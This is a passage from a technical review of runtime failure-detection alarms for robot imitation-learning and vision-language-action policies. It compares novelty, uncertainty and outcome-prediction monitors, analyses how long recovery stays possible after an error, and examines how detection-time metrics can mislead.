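A novelty alarm can be trained on successful runs alone, but these probes and forecasters also need failed runs. For OpenVLA, ReAP trained on 300 runs of a policy that failed almost half the time, which would provide about 140 failures. A policy that fails once in 100 runs would need about 14,000 runs to produce as many, and if the policy drives a car, each failure might be a crash.

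Liu, Dass and colleagues treat the states just before a person took over as failures, so nobody has to let the robot break anything. The classifier then learns to predict when people become worried, so it may also miss dangers that people notice late. Failures can also come from simulation, and some tasks need few of them. ReAP's monitor for a physical cube-picking robot was trained on only 40 runs of a policy that succeeded about half the time. Marking when a failure begins can also be cheap, since the language model used for VLA-TuG cost about one cent per failed run.

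Failed runs also make it possible to limit missed failures. VLA-TuG tests each possible threshold on successful and failed runs and accepts it only if two conditions hold with high confidence. The false-alarm rate must be at most $\alpha$, and the early true-positive rate, the share of failed runs with an alarm by the onset, must be at least $\beta$. If a share $p$ of all runs fail, the probability that an alarm belongs to a failed run is then at least

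$$\frac{p\beta}{p\beta + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 60%. No threshold passed in four to seven of 14 tested splits of the data into training and test tasks, depending on the targets, so the method gave none. An engineer would at least learn this before relying on the alarm. The guarantee covers only new runs from the same conditions.

### Unfamiliar actions and new tasks

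An outcome predictor can be badly wrong about an action that nobody has tried in a similar state. Errors can also accumulate, as small steering deviations can, when a model feeds its own predictions back in, as in the imagined futures of Liu, Dass and colleagues. If the errors grow by 10% per step, ten predictions can produce about 16 times the error of one. ReAP avoids this feedback by predicting the state $H$ steps ahead in a single prediction, but looking further ahead didn't help much. For $\pi_0$, its forecast scored 0.745 with a horizon of one step, 0.755 with ten and 0.736 with thirty.

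Hoque and colleagues address this by trusting the risk estimate only near the states on which the critic trained. In other states, the novelty signal triggers a request for human help regardless of the estimated risk. Liu, Dass and colleagues likewise check for novelty before they consult the failure classifier. Both systems therefore depend on a novelty alarm to detect when the prediction is unreliable, which is consistent with ThriftyDAgger's poor results without its novelty signal. Liu, Dass and colleagues apply the check to imagined states, so it can flag an unfamiliar state before the robot reaches it.

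New tasks are harder. Liu, Qing and colleagues trained ReAP on seven simulated tasks and tested it on three others, with OpenVLA as the policy. ReAP scored 0.568, not far above the 0.5 that a monitor would score if it never fired, even though ReAP could use successful runs of the new tasks to set its thresholds. The rival methods scored between 0.52 and 0.56.

A detector trained on one policy can also fail on another. When Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on runs of $\pi_{0.5}$, it ranked failed runs of another policy, ACT, above successful ones 94% of the time. When they trained it on ACT and tested it on $\pi_{0.5}$, the figure was only 56%. They suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ often misses an object and later returns for it, so a detector trained only on ACT's runs may mistake a recovery for a failure.

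One answer is to retrain the monitor for each new policy or task. VLA-TuG's probe trains in about seven seconds, but the robot must first fail at the new task often enough to provide the training data.

Outcome training doesn't solve the invisible ice on the bend either. If the lane is clear in 80% of runs and icy in 0.5%, and both produce the same image, the best possible estimate of the chance of failure from that image is about 0.6%. An alarm that fired there would stop about 160 cars on a clear road for each one it kept off the ice.

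## How long recovery stays possible after the first error

No monitor that relies on the camera will detect the ice, so the car will sometimes take the bend too fast. An alarm can then come only after the error, perhaps when the car starts to slide. The alarm is still useful if the car can recover at that point, which depends on how fast the situation gets worse and on what the response can still correct.

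### A drift that feeds itself

Suppose that the car's sideways offset from its proper line grows by a factor $\lambda$ at each step while the policy drives. A novelty alarm fires when the offset reaches 0.3 metres, and nothing can keep the car on the road once the offset passes 1.2 metres. The offset has to quadruple in between, so the lead time is

$$r - a = \frac{\ln(1.2/0.3)}{\ln \lambda} = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln \lambda}.$$

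Detecting the error and responding to it takes up some of this time. If the monitor averages its score over five steps and the robot then finishes a chunk of eight actions, the delay can reach 13 steps.

| Growth per step ($\lambda$) | Lead time | Left after a delay of 13 steps | Offset at which an alarm would leave 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 28.4 steps | 15.4 steps | 64 cm |
| 1.2 | 7.6 steps | None | 11 cm |
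| 1.5 | 3.4 steps | None | 6 mm |

With this delay, the alarm comes in time only if the offset grows by less than about 11% per step. Lowering the alarm's threshold would help at $\lambda = 1.2$ but would cause more false alarms. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the alarm would have to fire at an offset of six millimetres, and careful drivers weave by far more than that. A faster response may work better. With a delay of three steps, an alarm at the original threshold comes just early enough even at $\lambda = 1.5$.

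If $\lambda$ is below 1, the offset shrinks by itself, though repeated errors can still keep the car off its line. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and a new error of 5 centimetres to the same side at every step, the offset levels off at $0.05/(1-0.9) = 0.5$ metres, and the alarm fires even though the car would never have left the road.

Other failures cross both thresholds almost at once. A glass that slips from a gripper above a stone floor cannot be saved a few steps after it was in its normal position. The drift model gives no lead time in such cases, and an alarm would have to respond to something earlier, such as a loosening grip.

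### What one wrong action costs

Theorists usually measure recoverability by cost instead of time, as with $u$, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues use it to analyze DAgger. They consider a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, and show that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The proof hands the task from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ stand for a run in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Then $\pi_{1:T}$ is the learner alone, $\pi_{1:0}$ is the expert alone, and

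$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big].$$

The two runs in each bracket differ only in who acts at step $t$. Their costs can differ only if the learner errs at that step, and then by at most $u$ on average. The error probabilities add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the total extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.2 lost steps if $u = 2$ and 10 if $u = 100$, the same as the quadratic bound. DAgger finds a policy that satisfies such a bound, up to an additive constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

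Ross and colleagues note that $u$ stays small if the expert needs only a few steps to get back to the states it would otherwise have been in. Suppose each step's cost is proportional to the offset, and the expert removes a fifth of the remaining offset at each step. An error of 10 centimetres then has the same total cost as $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$ steps at 10 centimetres, however long the task is.

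The same argument applies to late alarms. If the learner takes $m$ wrong actions before the expert takes over, the expected extra cost is at most $mu$, provided the bound $u$ holds in every state the learner reached. In the lane-keeping run, a takeover at step 55 follows at most 15 wrong actions, so the expected extra cost is at most 30 steps if $u = 2$. A small $u$ in every state rules out a sudden point of no return, where a single action would lose most of the remaining task, but many small losses can still add up to a failed run.

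Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, call a task $\mu$-recoverable if one wrong action loses at most $\mu$ in this sense. On such a task, a learner that can consult the expert in the states it reaches loses only about $\mu|S|H/N$, up to logarithmic factors. Behavior cloning's worst-case loss still scales as $|S|H^2/N$, however easy the recoveries are. For $|S| = 20$ states, $H = 100$ steps, $N = 10{,}000$ runs and $\mu = 2$, these losses are 0.4 and 20 steps, ignoring constants. The demonstrations don't show these recoveries, but an alarm that calls the expert, even late, lets the robot benefit from them.

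### Whether errors grow while the policy drives

$u$ and $\mu$ describe what happens when the expert is in control. Until someone responds to the alarm, the learner is in control, and its policy helps determine $\lambda$. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the policy to make errors shrink.

They write $z$ for the difference between the current state and a demonstrated one, covering both the robot and its surroundings. Close to the demonstrations, this difference changes at approximately the rate

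$$\dot z = Az,$$

where the matrix $A$ depends on the policy, the robot and the surroundings. Errors die away if all eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real parts. A real eigenvalue $\sigma$ is the growth rate of an error in one particular direction, which multiplies the error by $e^{\sigma \Delta t}$ over a step of $\Delta t$ seconds. For a car that acts ten times a second, $\lambda = 1.2$ corresponds to $\sigma \approx 1.8$ per second.

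Training penalizes departures from the expert's actions, as usual, and also penalizes every eigenvalue with a positive real part. The first penalty is still needed because a robot could avoid the second by settling in one place and never finishing its task.

Computing the whole of $A$ requires a model of how the surroundings respond to the robot. Without such a model, the method only stabilizes $A_1$, the part that links the robot's error to itself, and keeps $A_2$, the influence of the surroundings on the robot, small. If the surroundings differ from the demonstrated ones by at most a distance $\epsilon$, and any initial error has died away, the robot's error at time $t$ is at most

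$$\frac{\lVert A_2\rVert\,\epsilon}{\lVert A_1\rVert}\left(e^{\lVert A_1\rVert t} - 1\right).$$

This bound grows exponentially even when the robot is stable, because the derivation replaces a decaying exponential with a growing one. With $A_1 = -1$ and $t = 10$, the bound is about $22{,}000\,\lVert A_2\rVert\epsilon$, while the integral it replaces is just under $\lVert A_2\rVert\epsilon$. Mehta and colleagues report that their policies were more robust than rival methods' policies in simulations and in air hockey with a physical robot arm. The analysis holds only near the demonstrations, so it gives no guarantee after a large error.

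Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the task is stable (the effects of any disturbance fade quickly) and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The result applies to learners that use only expert data and produce a smooth, deterministic policy based on the current state.

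A small invented system gives an idea of how this can happen. Two offsets, $x$ and $y$, change as follows if nobody acts:

$$x_{t+1} = -0.2x_t + 0.7y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = -0.7x_t + 1.2y_t.$$

Both eventually die away. The expert adds $0.7(x_t - y_t)$ to each, which halves both offsets at every step. But $y$ is zero throughout the demonstrations, so they only show the expert adding $0.7x_t$. A learner that copies this and ignores $y$ produces

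$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.7y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 1.2y_t.$$

Any disturbance to $y$ now grows by 20% per step, although both doing nothing and copying the expert completely would be stable. A disturbance of one millimetre takes about 31 steps to reach the alarm's threshold of 0.3 metres, then fewer than eight more to reach 1.2 metres.

The theorem does not apply if the demonstrations are spread out enough. In the example, some variation in $y$ would have revealed the missing part of the expert's rule, much as Pomerleau's shifted images showed ALVINN how to steer back. The theorem also does not cover policies that aren't smooth, that use more than the current state, or whose randomness varies strongly from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why action chunks and generative policies succeed.

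### Replaying failures to find the last chance

Nobody knows $\lambda$ for a robot folding a towel, but replayed failures can show how much time is available. Shangguan and colleagues collected 5,775 simulated and 254 physical runs of their box-carrying arm. Their binary search for the last useful emergency stop needs about six replays for a 1.2-second motion filmed at 30 frames per second. On the physical robot, someone has to put the box back each time.

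An alarm can also trigger a slowdown instead of a stop. In a trial on the robot, Shangguan and colleagues reduced the arm's speed as the predicted risk rose. A motion that had dropped the box after about 0.86 seconds then finished safely in 1.3 seconds, 0.1 seconds later than planned. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. A mild response like this can begin well before the last moment when an emergency stop would still help, and it does little harm if the alarm is false.

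Binary search assumes that if a stop works at one moment, it would also have worked at every earlier moment. This may be true of an emergency stop, but other interventions behave differently. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested every saved point of their failed runs, using 128,340 restarts. To allow for luck, they used a cautious estimate of the success rate. Three successes in four restarts would make a point recoverable, but two would not. They also ran 32 restarts at each point of 20 failures. In eight of these failures, the recovery manoeuvre's chance of success did not simply fall over time.

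The manoeuvre first freezes the arm for eight steps. If the gripper is closed, the arm moves down and opens the gripper. The arm then retracts, and the policy resumes after 20 or 30 steps in all. The table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable point.

| Policy and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable if the policy carries on | Recoverable with the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
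| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noise of 0.2 in its actions | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noise of 0.3 in its actions | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The manoeuvre helped in the first row but reduced the number of recoverable runs in the last two. When noise caused the failure, the policy could often succeed by trying again, and the manoeuvre probably wasted time or let go of an object the robot was holding properly.

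In 32 of the 66 failures in the first row, neither response could have led to recovery at any point. No alarm could have prevented these failures unless it triggered something else, such as a human takeover. When there was a last chance to recover, it usually came early. With the manoeuvre, the median last chance was at step 64 of 220, and three quarters came by step 80. A random alarm would therefore often be late too, which matters when judging the timing of real ones. In the tests of OpenVLA-OFT, about 73% of random alarms in recoverable failures came after the last chance.

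Some of this apparent irreversibility comes from a lack of time, because each restart kept the original deadline. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers gave $\pi_{0.5}$ as much time after a restart as a typical successful run takes, and the last chance to recover came a median of 30 steps later. A robot clearing a table with no time limit therefore has a later point of no return than one that must keep up with a production line.

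Liu and colleagues studied recovery from sudden disturbances in simulation. They pushed objects or the robot's base, briefly shifted its joints or moved an object during the task. Their irreversibility time is the moment after which none of the repairs they tested can restore success. An alarm counts as timely only if the new actions can begin before that moment, so they subtract the response delay from the time remaining at the alarm, as in the drift model. With their monitor, CheckVLA, timely alarms left about 13 steps, or 1.3 seconds, after the delay. At least one repair worked in 90% of runs after a light disturbance, 74% after a medium one and 42% after a heavy one.

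They also varied how long the robot took to switch to its new actions, starting from the same alarms each time. This shows what a slow response costs:

| Delay before the new actions begin | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|
| 0 steps | 55.8% |
| 1 step | 53.2% |
| 3 steps | 47.6% |
| 5 steps | 42.0% |
| 10 steps | 31.4% |

Each step of delay lowered success by about 2.4 percentage points on average. When the robot ignored the alarm and waited for the next scheduled chunk, success was 34.0%, slightly higher than when it responded after ten steps. By then much of the old chunk has already run, and replacing it may disturb a robot that was about to take a new observation anyway.

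A policy may recover more easily from an outside disturbance than from its own mistake, because the disturbance can interrupt it while it is doing well. Liu and colleagues therefore also examined 186 natural failures, and two annotators judged that 139 could still have benefited from a repair. In natural runs where the policy was confident but the monitor predicted trouble, 76% of failures were still recoverable in time, but the standard repair rescued only 31%.

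### Making a late alarm useful

One response to a late alarm is to return the robot to an earlier state. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe a system called Rewind-IL that returns the robot towards a state that has passed a safety check. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a recovery method that attaches to an existing policy without retraining it. Its tests cover policies that generate actions by flow matching or a related technique, and policies that generate them piece by piece, as a language model generates text.

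Returning to an earlier state doesn't help if the policy then repeats its mistake. Restoring a saved simulation rewinds the entire scene, which no physical robot can do. Yet when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored 61 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs without adding noise, the policy failed from every saved point. When they applied the recovery manoeuvre first, 31 of the 61 runs had a recoverable point. A rewound robot therefore also needs a different action, a different view or some randomness.

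A robot arm can retrace its path, but doing so won't right a cup it knocked over. In object-centric recovery, the robot acts on the displaced object. It might set the cup upright and push it back to a position that the demonstrations cover, after which the policy can continue. This works only if the cup is undamaged and within reach, and the recovery policy can handle cups lying on their sides.

CheckVLA replaces the rest of the current action chunk with new actions, which must continue smoothly from those already under way. The more the alarm's score exceeds its threshold, the further the new actions may depart from the old plan. In tests with disturbances, this repair rescued 16.9% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. A simpler repair, which generates a new chunk without regard to the old one, rescued 10.1% and spoiled 8.9%. If these rates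 stay the same elsewhere, CheckVLA's repair rescues more runs than it spoils when at least 14% of the interrupted runs would have failed, since $2.8/(16.9+2.8) = 0.14$. For the simpler repair, the figure is 47%. On natural runs, the full system raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%.

Starting again is the simplest response, but it can cost more than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the time of a typical successful run. A failed run of 220 steps then costs about 0.23 in time, which is the most an alarm can save, because the robot has to reset after a failure anyway. A false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt, or about 1.3 in total. If 13.7% of runs fail, a perfect detector that recognized every failure at the first step would save $0.137 \times 0.227 \approx 0.031$ per run. It would lose this gain if it also interrupted 2.8% of the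 successful runs, since

$$\frac{0.137 \times 0.227}{0.863 \times 1.30} \approx 0.028.$$

The limit rises to 3.3% if false alarms come early in a run, when they waste less time. Using the recovery manoeuvre instead of a reset cut the monitors' net penalty by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor was clearly better than never intervening for either policy on altered tasks. This calculation counts only lost time and resets. If a failure breaks the robot or injures someone, a much higher false-alarm rate is worth accepting.

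Recovery is easier when the error is only in what the robot sees. *ActFovea* (2026) presents a safeguard that checks whether a robot's images and actions stay consistent with each other. Lasting overlays on the camera image reduced a policy's success rate from 93.0% to 49.3%, and the safeguard raised it back to 90.3%. When the actions drifted, the safeguard raised success from 83.1% to 90.1%. When the camera only replayed old frames, the safeguard planned shorter and shorter movements and then stopped the robot, because it had no new information to use for recovery.

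If the policy replaces a bad action before the robot moves, there is nothing to undo. The checker in *Pre-VLA* (2026) judges each proposed action chunk and has the policy draw another if it rejects the first. On a test set, it rejected 98% of the bad chunks and 4.9% of the good ones. Of the chunks it rejected, 72% were bad, which implies that about 11% of all chunks were bad. Rejecting a good chunk only takes the time to draw and check another, so the checker can tolerate more false alarms than it could if each one caused a reset. This kind of check could keep the egg from breaking, but only if the policy sometimes proposes a gentler grip.

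## What measured detection times show

If a checker evaluates an action before the robot moves, any alarm it raises comes in time. But most monitors check a run in progress, so the case for replacing novelty with doubt or prediction depends on which signal crosses its threshold sooner at the same false-alarm rate. Several studies have timed these signals on the same runs, but most let the false-alarm rate differ between signals, and that difference can determine which signal looks fastest.

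### How a bad alarm can look early

Suppose 50 runs fail and 50 succeed, each run lasts up to 100 steps, and every failure becomes visible at step 60. The table compares four hypothetical alarms.

| Alarm | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | Mean detection time | Balanced accuracy | Timestep-wise accuracy | Early true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager: fires at step 2 of every run | 50 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 100% |
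| Picky: fires at step 10 of five obvious failures | 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 10% |
| Useful: fires at step 50 of most failures | 40 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 80% |
| Late: fires at step 90 of every failure | 50 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0% |

Mean detection time is the average step at which an alarm goes off in the failures it catches, divided by the time limit. It ignores false alarms and missed failures, so the eager alarm ranks first of the four even though it interrupts every run, and the picky alarm ranks second even though it misses nine in ten failures. Balanced accuracy counts those errors but ignores timing, so it gives the late alarm a perfect score. Agia and colleagues likewise count a warning at any step of a failed run as a detection.

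Römer and colleagues propose timestep-wise accuracy as a compromise. This measure, which Liu, Qing and colleagues used for ReAP, gives more credit for catching a failure earlier, and the score to beat is 0.5. It ranks the useful alarm first but doesn't distinguish the picky alarm from the late one.

The early true-positive rate separates those two because it counts only alarms that come by the visible onset. But it is meaningless without the false-alarm rate, since the eager alarm scores 100%. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore plot one rate against the other and average the early true-positive rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm that picks runs at random and fires at their first step has the same value for both rates, so its average is 20%, and an alarm that scores close to that is no better than guessing.

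### Novelty against doubt on five tasks

Römer and colleagues compared their two scores with each other and with earlier ones. In simulation, robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. Physical robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. The researchers calibrated each alarm on 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per physical task. These are the averages over the five tasks:

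| Alarm | What it watches | Mean detection time | Balanced accuracy | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest cluster | Observations | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Random network distillation | Observations | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Action-chunk entropy | Proposed actions | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Distillation and entropy together | Both | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| logpZO | Observations | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
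| STAC | Proposed actions | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The two fastest alarms both use observations, but one of them, the cluster distance, is an eager alarm that stayed silent in only 24% of the successful runs. Detection times for the three novelty scores also range from 0.09 to 0.35, a wider spread than the gap between the two action-based scores, so novelty scores have no typical speed.

Random network distillation's average detection time of 0.18 includes two tasks, sorting and the T-shaped object, on which it separated failures from successes so poorly that Römer and colleagues put its detection times in brackets. On the T-shaped object task, it fired after 2% of the time limit and had a balanced accuracy of 0.55. If it caught every failure on that task, it must also have fired in about nine in ten successful runs. On the other three tasks, its detection times average 0.24, compared with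 0.21 for entropy.

Neither alarm was consistently faster across the tasks in that average. Novelty was faster at stacking (0.16 against 0.27 for entropy) and with the chair (0.11 against 0.23), where the two alarms were about equally accurate. With the rope, entropy was faster (0.13 against 0.44) and more accurate.

### Speed bought with false alarms

The combined alarm fires only if both scores are above their thresholds. Römer and colleagues also tried a version that fires if either score is above its threshold, and they tested both versions with three kinds of threshold. The first is a constant based on the peak scores of successful runs. The second, a conformal band, is a curve that a new successful run should stay below throughout. The third takes a quantile at each moment separately, which controls false alarms less strictly because a successful run has another chance to cross it at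 every moment. If 5% of successful runs crossed it at each of 20 independent moments, 64% would cross it at least once. Scores at neighbouring moments are similar, so the real figure is lower.

Sorted by false alarms, the six versions look like this:

| Fires if | Threshold | Successes interrupted | Failures caught | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Constant | 13% | 59% | 0.45 |
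| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 16% | 72% | 0.47 |
| Both scores are high | Separate quantiles | 35% | 91% | 0.30 |
| Either score is high | Constant | 57% | 93% | 0.20 |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 82% | 98% | 0.08 |
| Either score is high | Separate quantiles | 95% | 100% | 0.02 |

All six use the same two scores, yet their mean detection time falls almost steadily from 0.47 to 0.02 as false alarms increase. A difference between two signals, such as 0.18 against 0.25, could therefore come entirely from their thresholds, and the main comparison does not rule this out. For each alarm, the researchers chose the threshold type and window length that gave the best timestep-wise accuracy across the tasks, then averaged over nominal false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. The combined alarm interrupted 35% of successful runs, partly because separate quantiles do not guarantee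 the nominal rate and partly because many test runs were in changed scenes.

Requiring both scores delays detection but greatly reduces false alarms. Römer and colleagues conclude that most failures involve unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions at the same time. Where a failure could injure someone, they suggest the "either" version with a constant threshold, which caught 93% of failures at 0.20 and interrupted 57% of successes.

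### An alarm that measures elapsed time

As Agia and colleagues designed it, STAC is slow because it compares a running sum with the final sums of successful runs. Those runs stop when the task is done, while a failed run often continues to the time limit. If each comparison of plans adds about 1 and the threshold is 25, a stalled robot whose plans are no less consistent than usual sets off the alarm at about the 26th comparison only because it is still running, which a timer could detect just as well.

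In a separate test, Römer and colleagues compared running sums with sums over a sliding window. Running sums sometimes raised accuracy but delayed the alarms a lot, and they worked best on tasks where failed runs lasted far longer than successful ones. Running sums may not explain STAC's detection time of 0.42 in the main comparison, where they tuned each alarm's window and threshold.

Xu and colleagues used STAC with its running sum in simulations of four tasks, with the camera either fixed or bumped partway through. Times are in steps:

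| Task | Camera | Average successful run | STAC, constant threshold | STAC, time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg | Fixed | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Nut on a peg | Bumped | 195 | 373 | 118 |
| Passing a hammer | Fixed | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Passing a hammer | Bumped | 484 | 638 | 241 |
| Assembling a frame | Fixed | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Assembling a frame | Bumped | 505 | 675 | 304 |
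| Moving a can | Fixed | 116 | 384 | 306 |
| Moving a can | Bumped | 116 | 386 | 208 |

In every setting, STAC with its original threshold fired after the average successful run had ended. logpZO was among the three fastest of nine scores in seven of the eight settings. It also ranked first in more than half of the 16 accuracy comparisons, while STAC ranked first in four. Half of these settings had a fixed camera, so the result does not depend only on external shift. This is the best evidence in these studies that a score based on observations can outperform one based on actions when the environment stays the same.

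The comparison was uneven, however, because logpZO had a time-varying threshold and STAC a constant one. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a time-varying threshold too, it fired before the average successful run had ended in six of the eight settings. It is unclear how many more false alarms this caused, because they report only detection time and weighted accuracy for this comparison. Weighted accuracy uses the policy's success rate as the weight on the share of failures caught. On the nut task with a fixed camera, about 90% of runs succeed, so an alarm that always fires would score about 0.90. STAC's rise from 0.38 to 0.76 there could therefore have come with many more false alarms.

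The average length of a successful run is also a lenient deadline for an alarm. If the nut slips out of the gripper at step 60, an alarm at step 119 comes before the average of 151 steps, but almost six seconds after the slip if the robot acts ten times a second.

### Alarms compared with the visible failure

A stricter test requires someone to mark when each failure began. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) did this by hand in *FailureSpot* for 500 simulated runs each of $\pi_0$, OpenVLA, and $\pi_0$-FAST, which compresses its action chunks into a few tokens. They marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. They also marked when it got back on course, because some runs go wrong for a while and still succeed. If alarms are scored by the run's final outcome, an alarm during such a stretch counts as false, even though it was correct at that moment.

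Their main measure is the chance that a step at which the robot is going wrong gets a higher score than a step at which it is not. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results on tasks absent from the detectors' training:

| Score | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot | 90.5% | 85.8% | 63.0% |
| SAFE | 76.6% | 81.9% | 64.7% |
| logpZO, adapted | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.4% |
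| STAC, one plan at a time | 64.2% | 83.9% | Not applicable |
| Action signals alone | 30.7% | 73.3% | 61.3% |

The figures for FailureSpot, SAFE and the action signals are for the simpler of two network designs. The adapted logpZO compares successful runs with failed ones, so it is no longer a pure novelty score. It performed better than STAC on $\pi_0$ but worse on $\pi_0$-FAST.

The last row comes from a test of FailureSpot's parts. Before any human labeling, the detector learns from a score that rises when successive plans disagree and when movements are large. On $\pi_0$, a detector that learned from this score alone did worse than guessing. It reached only 37% to 42% even with the other network design on tasks from its training. On $\pi_0$-FAST, the same method reached 69% to 76%.

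The reason is probably that the policies fail in different ways. $\pi_0$ often repeats an unsuccessful grasp with nearly the same movements, so its plans agree and the score stays low. $\pi_0$-FAST tends to swing its arm about, which raises both parts of the score. Reversing the score would improve detection on $\pi_0$ but ruin it on $\pi_0$-FAST, and an engineer would have to see the policy fail before knowing whether to reverse it. This is strong evidence against treating action signals as a general replacement for novelty, because they miss a policy that keeps making the same mistake with steady movements.

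Ma and colleagues also compared alarm times with the marked onsets. At the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average onset, but individual alarms could still have been late. For example, if two failures become visible at steps 20 and 80 and their alarms come at steps 60 and 30, the average alarm (step 45) precedes the average onset (step 50), even though the alarm for the first failure is 40 steps late.

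### Matching the false-alarm rate

Podolinsky and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each alarm with that run's onset and comparing detectors over the same range of false-alarm rates. The next table gives the average early true-positive rates for GR00T-N1.7, a policy from the chipmaker NVIDIA, on simulated tasks. "New tasks" were absent from the detector's training, which did include similar tasks. For "new skills", the training left out a whole type of behavior, such as pushing buttons.

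| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.9% | 40.2% | 39.0% |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 64.6% | 40.4% | 30.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6% | 30.6% | 15.9% |
| STAC | 21.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| FailureSpot | 26.3% | 20.4% | 19.6% |
| ActProbe | 12.6% | 22.7% | 13.6% |

The probes that read the policy's activations, VLA-TuG and SAFE, clearly beat the detectors built on action consistency, several of which score close to the 20% expected from guessing. One possible reason is that in 37% of the failures on these tasks, the robot went for the wrong object, which it can do with consistent plans.

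The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies, did slightly better than VLA-TuG on familiar tasks, but its performance fell sharply on new skills. The score used here is the distance to steps from successful runs minus the distance to steps from failed runs. It doesn't measure novelty, because a step equally far from both gets a score of zero, however strange it is. The other two distance-based detectors in the study work the same way, so their results don't measure how soon a pure novelty alarm would have fired either.

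FailureSpot's poor figures are compatible with the better results in its own paper because the two studies measure different things. A score that jumped one step after every onset would rank nearly all steps correctly by Ma and colleagues' measure but have an early true-positive rate of zero. FailureSpot's focus on steps from the onset onward probably also lowers its figures here. Podolinsky and colleagues used other policies and tasks, and had to rebuild FailureSpot from its description because no code was public. On an easier set of simulated tasks with the policy $\pi_{0.5}$, their version reached 61.9% on familiar tasks and 36.2% on new ones, where recurrent SAFE reached 34.9%.

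An operator needs the rates at a single threshold rather than an average over many. With a target of 10% false alarms, VLA-TuG gave an alarm by the visible onset in 53% of failures on familiar tasks and interrupted 9% of successes. On unfamiliar tasks, it caught 35% of failures in time and interrupted 16% of successes. Doubling the target to 20% raised those last two rates to 62% and 37%. The alarm was therefore late or absent in a large share of failures, even though the method learned from failed runs and had until the visible onset to give an alarm.

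VLA-TuG's lead over SAFE is not always reliable either. On new tasks with a physical robot arm, VLA-TuG averaged 25.8% and SAFE 25.1%, neither far above guessing. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset one second later, SAFE took the lead on these tasks, because the change turned more of SAFE's late alarms than VLA-TuG's into early ones. In simulation, on the tasks in the table and their variants, VLA-TuG kept its rank after a shift of two seconds.

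### What caused the failures

The argument that novelty alarms come too late concerns failures caused by the policy's own errors, but many of the failures in these studies began with a change to the scene. Römer and colleagues altered the size of the blocks, the shape of the T, the twist of the rope and the starting position of the chair. Each change was present before the policy acted. A novelty alarm can easily precede the failure in such runs, so an early alarm there doesn't count against the argument. Their tests also included unchanged scenes, but the average detection times combine both kinds of run.

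Xu and colleagues changed the scene in most of their physical tests. In one, a person pulled on the towel after the robot made the first fold. Podolinsky and colleagues partly blocked the main camera in half the runs of one set of tasks. Ma and colleagues used standard tasks without deliberate changes, so their failures, along with those in the fixed-camera runs of Xu and colleagues, probably involve the most policy-induced shift.

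Like the camera bumps, other changes to the scene predict the outcome poorly. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times with altered backgrounds, cameras, instructions, lighting, image noise, layouts or robot positions. A classifier given only the first image and the instruction flagged 85% of the altered runs and 6% of unaltered ones. An alarm based on this classifier would sound before any error in the runs it flagged. But 751 of the 1,400 altered runs succeeded, so if the flags were unrelated to the outcome, more than half of the alarms in altered runs would be false.

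Zhu and colleagues therefore use a second model, which predicts failure from the type of change, the actions so far and the policy's activations. After 60 actions, it gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 85% of the time, or 79% without the activations. Comparing runs after the same number of actions removes the advantage that running sums gain when failed runs last longer.

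### Why the first error is still missing

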